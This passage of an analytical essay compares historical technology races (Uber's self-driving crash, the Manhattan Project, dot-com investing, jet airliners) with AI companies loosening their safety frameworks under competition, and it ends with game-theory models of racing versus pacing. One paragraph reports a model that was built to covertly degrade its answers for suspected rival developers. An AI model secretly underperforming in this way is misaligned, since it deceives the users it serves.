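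Other evidence weakens the link. Kalanick had left nine months before the crash. The unit's managers feared that his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut them down, and they planned a demonstration ride to show him their progress. They might have hurried to impress him even if they had expected several companies to share the market. The engineers who limited emergency manoeuvres said they did so for safety, because sudden braking on a false alarm could cause a collision. Uber had disabled Volvo's system to avoid possible radar interference. Neither the NTSB's probable cause nor any of its 19 findings mentions competition.

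Waymo was in the same race and had a much better safety record, so the race alone did not cause the crash. Waymo was also the leader, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower has the most to gain from cutting safety. The fear of coming second probably explains why Uber had so many immature cars on public roads, but it explains less well why nobody checked what the operators were doing.

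The shortcut also delayed Uber, which stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it started again, it used two people per car, and in late 2019 it was still driving only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. By then, engineers had solved the radar problem by changing a frequency.

### Nuclear weapons

The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would have one first. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazi rule working in Birmingham, wrote in a memorandum of March 1940 that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon. They thought the best reply would be to threaten to use a similar one. They considered it intolerable to have no bomb, but by their reasoning even one built after Germany's would be worth a great deal, because it could deter a German attack.

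The German programme was much smaller than the Allies feared. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) describes how the army and the physicists concluded by 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept the work at the scale of laboratory research. British intelligence later held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. In the transcripts, which Britain released in 1992, several of them at first refuse to believe the news of Hiroshima.

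In November 1944, while the race was still on, an American team called the Alsos mission, sent to find out how far Germany had got, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that no German bomb was in prospect. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project at the end of the year. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalls that many of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. The government's reasons to continue included the war with Japan, the future balance of power with the Soviet Union and the roughly $2 billion of public money the project cost.

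Some of the clearest trades of safety for speed came after the Strasbourg discovery. In December 1944, the plant at Hanford, in Washington state, began dissolving irradiated uranium to extract plutonium. If workers dissolved the uranium too soon after irradiation, radioactive iodine escaped through the stacks. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting 40 days longer would have removed about 97 percent of it. Michele Gerber (1992), in *On the Home Front*, uses declassified records to show that Hanford released most of its iodine in the first few years, when operators kept cooling times short to produce plutonium sooner.

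The first nuclear test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The Manhattan Project's leaders were under pressure to hold it before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam. They went ahead after a night of storms, without evacuating nearby residents. Five days later the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, wrote in a now-declassified memorandum that fallout had been a potentially very serious hazard across a strip almost 90 miles long. He recommended that any repeat of the test be held at least 150 miles from inhabited areas.

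Physicists on the same project did check for the worst possible accident, calculating whether an explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this possibility in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), also secret at the time. People in a hurry may still examine a danger that would kill them too, even if they neglect one to their neighbours.

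Fear of Germany therefore started the race but doesn't explain why it continued at the same pace. An organisation that has hired tens of thousands of people and built whole towns has other reasons to finish. Similarly, if AI investors stopped believing in a single winner, the companies would still have data centres and contracts as reasons to continue.

#### The American monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon yet made. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage hope for this kind of monopoly.

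The United States got surprisingly little from its atomic monopoly. Soviet allies took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs, and the Western allies broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was determined not to look intimidated and may have bargained harder because of the bomb. The monopoly may still have discouraged Stalin from starting a war, but this is hard to prove either way.

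The monopoly was also thinner than it looked. David Alan Rosenberg (1982), in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950*, published these declassified totals:

| Date | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 |
| July 1946 | 9 |
| July 1947 | 13 |
| July 1948 | 50 |

None of the bombs was ready to use, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. A few dozen bombs would not have been certain to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union, and many Americans would have opposed an unprovoked attack. The sole owner of a technology can therefore still have too little of it to dominate its rivals. This is a reason not to assume that the first superintelligence would guarantee its owner dominance, but the comparison is limited because a company can copy software far faster than Hanford could make plutonium.

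The Soviet Union survived coming second in the race for the atomic bomb, though Stalin did not rely on that. The Soviet programme used prison labour and put speed ahead of almost everything. Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013) compares Hanford with its Soviet counterpart near Chelyabinsk, which poured radioactive waste into the Techa river while people downstream were drinking from it. The Soviet Union cut safety more than the United States had, as the Armstrong model would predict for a follower. Stalin's government also treated workers brutally in industries where there was no race, so competition is only partly to blame.

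#### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed that the Soviets were about to gain a large lead in long-range missiles. In a secret estimate of August 1958, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, analysts had used photographs from the first spy satellites to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States already had.

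Kennedy's government still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the correction. Desmond Ball (1980), in *Politics and Force Levels*, attributes the number largely to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress, and much less to any calculation of what the country needed. Taxpayers paid for this race, and the Air Force and the missile makers gained from it.

The Air Force also feared that a surprise missile attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept some in the air with nuclear weapons on board. On 24 January 1961 one of these aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In a 1969 memorandum that the government released in 2013, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. An exaggerated fear led fairly directly to this danger, since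 10 to 25 inaccurate missiles could not have destroyed bombers spread over dozens of bases. But commanders might have wanted bombers in the air anyway, as insurance against a Soviet force that would grow.

Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in claims that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. They think China's public conduct doesn't yet look like such a race. Disproving the missile gap took about four years and a new kind of satellite, but satellite photographs can't show how capable a rival's unreleased model is.

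### The dot-com boom

Internet investors in the late 1990s held a version of this belief, with the slogan "get big fast." They expected scale and network effects to let the first company with enough users take over its online market. They therefore thought a startup should spend whatever it took to grow, and worry about profit after its rivals had gone. The online grocer Webvan ordered a chain of automated warehouses before it knew whether the first one could make money, and went bankrupt in 2001.

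*Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?* (2007), by Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller, tested the doctrine on companies that had sent business plans to one venture fund. Of these companies, 48 percent were still operating in 2004, four years after the crash. That survival rate matched or exceeded those of other young industries, such as early car making. Companies that had raised venture capital or similar funding were no more likely to survive than those that had not. Many survivors were small niche businesses, which could not last according to the doctrine.

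A company can survive for years, though, without ever repaying its investors. Amazon got big fast and eBay benefited from strong network effects, and a fund that owned either could afford many failures. The doctrine was wrong as a general rule for internet companies but right for a few markets. Even in those markets, the first company to enter didn't always win. Google started in 1998, when Yahoo and AltaVista were already famous.

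Goldfarb and colleagues explain the investors' behaviour with a model of herding, in which a belief spreads because people copy each other's choices. Such a belief may need very little evidence. In a simplified example, each fund privately studies whether fast growth pays, and each study has a two-thirds chance of being right. The first two funds both back fast growth. The third fund's own study finds that it doesn't pay, but two favourable studies outweigh one, so the fund follows the others. Every later fund does the same, because the third fund's choice revealed nothing about its own study. If fast growth doesn't pay, there is still a one in nine chance that the first two studies are both wrong, and a hundred funds could then back it on the strength of those two studies. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the real herding may have put too much money into too few companies and left promising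 small ones without any.

Physical safety was rarely at stake in the dot-com boom, so the boom is better evidence about winner-take-all beliefs than about their dangers. Companies cut quality instead. In 2000 seven online retailers paid a total of $1.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges over orders they had failed to deliver on time the previous Christmas. Some were websites of old retail chains, which suggests that the rush was not limited to venture-funded startups.

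### Jet airliners

Aircraft makers have also risked their companies to be first, and flying became far safer during those races. The British company de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in May 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, simulated thousands of flights, and found that repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal. De Havilland had run fatigue tests, but on a section that earlier tests had accidentally strengthened. By the time a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, Boeing's 707 was only weeks behind, and Boeing and Douglas took most of the market. De Havilland gained little from its six-year lead, while its rivals read the findings and learned from its failure without bearing the losses.

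*Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) calculates that the worldwide risk of dying in an accident or attack on a passenger flight fell by a factor of 39, from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

Airlines provide a partial test of whether more competition makes an industry less safe. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling their fares and routes, and new companies quickly entered the market. Nancy Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1992) reviews the evidence and finds no sign that deregulation made flying more dangerous, and accident rates kept falling. However, her earlier *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Lack of money may therefore threaten safety more than the number of rivals does. But airlines were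 competing for customers on many routes and none expected to win the whole market, so this evidence applies more to ordinary competition than to races for a monopoly.

Several things discouraged carelessness in aviation. A crash is impossible to hide, and it often kills the company's own crew. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's share price fell significantly after a crash it was to blame for, but not after other crashes. Victims' families can sue. Regulators must approve each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, so a manufacturer that skips the required tests can't sell its aircraft for passenger use. Accident investigators, who are independent of manufacturers and regulators, publish findings that every company can use. Most of these pressures were missing in Tempe. Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan,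 and no federal standard covered its self-driving software.

In terms of the Armstrong model, approval rules limit how much speed a company can gain by cutting safety, and liability makes a disaster more expensive for the company that causes it. Neither requires anyone to change their mind about the value of winning.

These protections can fail. In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus and responded by updating its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. The resulting 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A US House committee's *Final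 Committee Report* (2020) on the aircraft blamed, among other things, financial pressure to compete with Airbus and a regulator that had delegated too much of its work to Boeing's own employees. The protections failed even though Boeing believed it would lose important customers rather than the whole market, and second place was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

Aviation became safe partly by learning from many accidents, each of which killed at most a few hundred people and left the rest of the industry flying. That method would work for AI failures of a similar size, but not for a first accident so severe that it left no chance to learn from it.

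### Which races people remember

Races that end in disaster are easier to remember than those that end quietly. Suppose 10 of 100 races for a monopoly ended in disaster. If people remember all 10 disasters but only one in ten of the other 90 races, then 53 percent of the 19 races they remember ended in disaster, compared with 10 percent of all 100.

Evidence about motives is selective too. Levandowski's texts became public because Waymo sued, and journalists looked for pressure inside Uber because a woman had died. An investigator who starts from an accident can nearly always find someone who was in a hurry, but engineers at a company with no lawsuit and no crash may have written the same things. If they did, the phrase "second place is first loser" would predict very little about safety.

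Investors probably overestimate how common winner-take-all outcomes are, because they hear a great deal about the companies that came to dominate search and online retail and little about markets where several competitors made decent profits. The history of nuclear races can also mislead, because a full-scale nuclear war, unlike most disasters, might have left few historians to record it. The fact that the Cold War ended without one is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Rendall and colleagues add that states have grown complacent for this reason and behave as if deterrence will always work.

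Goldfarb and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from business plans, which the founders wrote before anyone knew who would succeed. Researchers could study safety the same way by listing companies at the start of a race, recording what the founders and investors then believed about finishing second, and years later counting the accidents and skipped tests at all of them, including the little-known ones.

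## How AI companies have changed their safety commitments under competition

Most large AI companies now publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they promise once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The companies date their revisions, so outsiders can compare what they promised at different times. A change in a company's promises is only indirect evidence of a change in its conduct, because a company can follow a weak framework carefully or ignore a strong one.

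### OpenAI's rival clause and shorter tests

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. The framework covers severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

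These conditions rule out a silent race to the bottom, but they tie OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful rival. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose one unguarded model creates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and each further one adds one percentage point, because most attackers would have used the first model anyway. Each company could call its own addition too small to matter, yet five more releases would double the risk to 10 percent. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

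OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company will handle persuasion through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. Its reason, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, was unrelated to competition.

The Decoder points out that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine the o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

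Companies can sometimes shorten testing without reducing safety. OpenAI writes that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and therefore needs automated tests that keep up, with slower expert studies to check them. If a program can do in a day what used to take a team a month, a company can do the same testing in less time. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and the late discoveries in GPT-4 suggest that people need time to find the others.

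### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause training if a model became capable enough to need stronger security than the company had. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic wrote that it would in that case "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 is a set of safeguards for models that could, for example, help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

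Williams and Freund trace the exception in Anthropic's promise to its first version, which let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised to press the US government to act.

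On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer study safety at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do. The board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

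Anthropic now promises different things depending on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All its close competitors can make that argument | To be at least as safe as they are, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
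| It is in a close race with a careless rival | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the most dangerous situation in race models, and frontier AI companies have had only short leads over their competitors. Since April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has included a statement that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover, and the statement remains in the July version. Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification.

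The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. Under the July definition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is close to a doubling, but too uncertain to show whether the company has reached that threshold.

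Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, but it turned some future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

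Google DeepMind made a similar reservation two months before OpenAI did. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, applies its strictest rules to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that enables the same catastrophe, those rules may no longer apply to Meta's model, so Meta's obligations can shrink without any change to the text.

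xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final one within three months. It finished in August, after releasing its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report. This suggests that safety documents were a low priority, but xAI had no earlier, stricter policy to abandon, so it is weak evidence that competition made the company less careful.

### The case for not stopping alone

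Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" because competitors were "blazing ahead". If a company stops training, its model is soon outdated. Its researchers can then study only systems less dangerous than the ones its rivals are building, and its customers' spending goes to those rivals and funds the next generation of models. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

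To illustrate this argument, suppose three companies are equally likely to build the first superintelligence, and one is more careful than the others. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful company wins and 20 percent if either of the others does, so the overall risk is 16.7 percent. If the careful company stops, one of the others will win, and the risk rises to 20 percent.

The result depends on the assumption that only the first superintelligence matters. If each company's AI could independently cause a catastrophe, with the same probabilities, the overall risk would be 42 percent with all three companies in the race and 36 percent after the careful one stopped. A pause might also change what others do. In the original example, if a pause could lead governments to pass rules that cut the risk to 5 percent, pausing would lower the overall risk as long as the chance of it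 leading to those rules was above 22 percent. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that might have prompted collective action, though they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

In the post announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. It had expected to know when a model became dangerous enough to require new safeguards. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end. The US government had also become less interested in regulating AI. Finally, some safeguards may be impossible for any single company to put in place, and the research organisation RAND describes its highest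 level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept.

### The critics and the people who left

Many people had understood the old policy as binding. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026), one longtime critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound them "to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund point out that the old text gave the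 company a way out, but agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

Critics also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's retreat without copying its new reports. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does. They add that it could have made promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

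Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Coxon considered Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

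The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low. His statement is in some ways stronger evidence than a resignation, because as a current employee he had more to lose. People who quit know what happened inside, but they are a small, self-selected part of a company that now has more than 5,000 employees.

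On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February policy change. By 24 November they counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing.

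*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters the next day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it was trying to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. There is some evidence of such a race. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union later made such frameworks mandatory for some developers.

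### Cases of restraint

Companies have also given up speed, sales or capability for safety:

- Anthropic at first offered its Claude Mythos model by invitation only. By June 2026 about 200 vetted organisations in more than 15 countries had access.
- OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it in August.
- Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent.

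Moonshot's decision is surprising because Moonshot is behind, and race models predict that followers cut safety first. It was also publishing the new model's weights, so it could not withdraw the model later if people misused it. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement in hacking ability, and the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

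Limiting who can use a model protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow the race if the company keeps using the model for its own research. It can also help sales. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the restrictions on Mythos became part of its appeal to customers who want AI they can trust.

Some measures that look like safeguards protect a company's lead instead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a hidden control that worsened the model's answers when someone seemed to be using it to develop a rival frontier model. Within hours, researchers found a description of the control in the model's safety documentation. Anthropic apologised and made the control visible, but kept the restriction.

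The clearest financial sacrifice was over how customers use AI. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract, and the Defense Secretary declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic told a court that billions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at stake. It accepted this cost in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause.

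Figures on safety staff and spending would be better evidence than any of these cases, but companies publish few. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees for security and related work, not counting alignment research. At its present size, that would be at least 250 people. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible for this work never received that computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

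### What drove the changes

The next table lists the main reductions in safety commitments and sorts the evidence for the reasons behind them. "Stated" means the company gave the reason, "reported" means journalists did, and "possible" means the explanation is plausible but no document supports it.

| Change | Rivals | New technical knowledge | Governments | Customers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
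| OpenAI's shorter tests | Reported | Stated, for automating tests | No sign | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI's rival clause | Stated | No sign | No sign | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion | Possible | Stated | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard (May 2025) | Possible | Stated | No sign | No sign | Possible |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | Stated | Stated | Stated | Possible | Possible |

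The fourth row shows a small change that Anthropic made in the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect. The company decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when the company had to meet it.

None of these documents cites pressure from investors as a reason. The closest is a remark in Anthropic's February policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is only weak evidence that investors had no influence, because a company that had weakened its safeguards to please them would be unlikely to say so publicly.

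*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues from the timing of Anthropic's policy changes that investors had paid for growth that a pause would destroy. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it published its first policy, and it dropped its promise to pause in the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any later change would have come at a higher valuation. The April 2026 revision also did, though it strengthened outside oversight.

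Investors may not have cared whether Anthropic did more or less on safety, as long as its revenue grew. SaferAI, an organisation that grades AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, but the company kept raising money at higher valuations. Investors also tolerated its quarrel with the Pentagon, and its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion in the three months that followed.

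Competition from rivals is the best-documented cause of these changes, but investors could be part of why rivals matter. Executives afraid of falling behind would describe this as pressure from competitors even if they worried most about their next funding round.

### What ownership structures can block

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This helps them defend a costly delay if shareholders sue, but doesn't oblige them to delay. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue over how directors balance the two, which leaves out people whom an accident might harm.

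The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, two months after the company dropped its promise to pause. Since then, the Trust has also been able to demand outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The board only has to consult the Trust on changes to the safety policy. The founders' votes protect the company from a takeover or a shareholder revolt, and would equally protect a decision to speed up.

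Other companies have different protections. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and a non-profit foundation appoints its directors. It agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. xAI gave up its public benefit status in 2024. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can't force him to speed up or slow down.

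All these structures limit what investors can order a company to do, but the company still needs people to buy its shares in the next funding round and still has to pay for computing power it has already ordered. Anthropic weakened its policy while its investors had little formal power, so shareholder votes can't have been the cause, though the company's need for investors' money could have been.

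### Data that would isolate investors' beliefs

To measure the effect of investors' beliefs on safety, researchers would need to ask a company's backers, before each funding round, how much they thought second place would be worth. They would also need the terms of the investment and, for every model, the days of testing, the number of safety staff and the share of computing power used for safety. If companies with winner-take-all backers then cut testing from 60 days to 40, while similar companies with other backers cut it from 60 to 50, the 10-day difference would be a first estimate of the effect.

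The estimate would be too high if such investors had picked founders who already planned to hurry. A shock from outside AI would help researchers check for this. For example, if a fall in the oil price forced a sovereign fund out of a round and investors with different beliefs replaced it, researchers could see whether the same founders changed their testing. Because there are only a handful of frontier companies, researchers would also need board minutes and letters to investors, which might show whether anyone mentioned the next funding round when a release date moved. As with the texts from Uber, these documents may be most likely to become public through a lawsuit.

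## When shared expectations can sustain restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. Such promises can lead to restraint or to a race, depending on what the companies expect. A company may expect its rivals to pace, meaning to slow down or pause so that safety work can keep up. It may also expect second place to be worth something. A small game shows why these expectations need separate treatment:

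| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Pacing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. This is an assurance game, so whether both pace or both race depends on how much each trusts the other to pace.

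Now suppose a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes more. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than 4*p* however much the company trusts its rival. Even a company that was certain of its rival's restraint would race. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, and promises can't help unless they change the payoffs.

The value of second place is what a company gets if it paces and its rival doesn't. Raising it lowers the trust a company needs:

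| Racing alone pays | Pacing alone pays | Trust a company needs before it will pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 50% |

The bottom two rows divide the same total of 5. Moving 1.5 of it from the winner to the loser turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general condition. If *a* is the payoff when both pace, *b* from pacing alone, *c* from racing alone and *d* when both race, and if *a* is above *c* and *d* above *b*, a company needs trust of more than

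(*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)].

They also point out that trust and payoffs affect each other. A company that sees how little its rival would gain by racing alone has more reason to trust that rival. A smaller prize spread can therefore both lower the trust each company needs and raise the trust it has.

Even firms that trust each other may take more risk when a lead wins more of the market. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which two firms trust each other and see each other's every move. If they split the market equally whatever their capabilities, they stop once the hazard of a disaster reaches 30 percent a year (taking the model's unit of time as a year). If a one-year lead wins 73 percent of the market, they may carry on until the hazard reaches 80 percent.

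### Pacing behind a safety threshold

In that model, a firm that stops can never start again, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. It examines when they would pace themselves without a government forcing them to. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

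At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace along the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but nobody risks a disaster. Racing together is therefore better for both when the hazard is below

(1 − *g*)(α − β).

A higher cutoff comes from considering a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. If the leader drops to the safe pace, it removes the danger until its rival catches up, but gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth. If the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even against such a rival, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

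Suppose α is 60 percent a year, β is 40 percent, and the threshold rises at half the top speed. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, the model gives these results:

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing |
| 10% to 30% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 30% | Pacing |

In the top row, low hazard rules out permanent pacing, but racing is certain to be the sole outcome only if the firms also discount the future heavily.

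In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the hazard is 15 percent and investors want a return of 25 percent a year, each firm is worth 6.7 times its current annual profit if both pace and 5 times if both race. Both firms prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the assurance game again, with payoffs derived from the hazard and the market instead of assumed.

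Firms that trust each other may still race if they wait too long to pause. In the same example, both firms keep racing if the frontier is so far above the threshold that safety work would need more than about 15 months to catch up. They would give up too much growth during a pause that long, and the models they had already built would stay dangerous in the meantime.

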